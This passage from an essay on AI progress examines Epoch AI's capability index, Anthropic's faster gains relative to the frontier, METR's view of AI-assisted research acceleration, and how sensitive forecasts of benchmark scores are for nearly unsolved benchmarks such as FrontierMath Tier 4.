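Epoch AI's public scores suggest that Anthropic's faster pace came partly from catching up with other developers. Its best score on the public index rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 13 points a year. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, which is 22 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier pace. Over the same months, the highest score from any developer stayed close to its steady trend of 14 points a year. Anthropic was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and held the record by June, so its pace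 could rise without any acceleration at the frontier.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The index alone can't support that figure, because it measures only how fast models improve, not why. METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

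These estimates matter for safety decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Forecasting scores on a single benchmark

For individual benchmarks, Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score. To forecast a benchmark score, one can extend the ECI trend to a future date and read the expected score off that benchmark's curve.

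For partly solved benchmarks, the evidence for forecasting is encouraging but mostly indirect. Ruan and colleagues predicted stronger models' scores from weaker ones, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the missing scores of newly released models. Both groups already had some of the new models' scores. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet also requires predicting its capability, which Pimpale and colleagues did over short periods.

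Ho and colleagues suggest that their trend could be used this way but did not test the idea. They warn that a forecaster should first check whether differences between abilities matter on the benchmark being forecast. If they do, extending the trend in the benchmark's own scores may work better than using the index.

Forecasts for barely solved benchmarks are much more sensitive to small errors. If capability rises steadily, the time until the best model scores 50% is

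(difficulty − current capability)/(points gained per year).

When models at 150 and 155 score 2% and 4%, as in the earlier example, the estimated difficulty is 22 points above the stronger model. At 14 points a year, closing that gap takes about 19 months. If the stronger model had scored 3%, the forecast would be three years, and at 5% it would be about 13 months. With the original scores, a pace of 11 or 16 points a year gives about 24 or 17 months. A single percentage point in one low score can therefore matter more than the uncertainty about the speed of progress.

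None of the studies discussed here reports a direct test of such a forecast, which would mean using an early fit to predict when models would solve a benchmark they still almost entirely failed, then comparing the prediction with what happened. Ho and colleagues compare the difficulty of estimating such a benchmark's position with Owen's 2024 finding that scores are especially hard to forecast before they reach the steep part of the curve.

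FrontierMath Tier 4 gives a rough idea of how such a forecast might have done. Grok 4 solved one problem, which implied a difficulty for the benchmark between 164 and 194, depending on the slope. A forecaster who started from GPT-5 in August 2025 and added 13 points a year would have expected the best model to reach 50% between September 2026 and the end of 2028.

The later estimate of 161.6 puts the 50% point earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, has an index of 161.7 in Epoch AI's September data, so by that estimate even the most optimistic date was about five months too late, and the most pessimistic was more than two and a half years too late. But this comparison is a reconstruction from one early score, and Epoch AI changed both the index and some of Tier 4's problems in the meantime. It also compares the forecast with a fitted curve rather than with the date a model actually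 scored 50%.

To test the forecasts fairly, researchers could take several benchmarks on which the best score is below 5%, publish a predicted date and an interval for each, and leave the fit unchanged while new models came out. Running the same test on partly solved benchmarks would show how much of the error comes from the capability trend and how much from the missing upper part of the curve.
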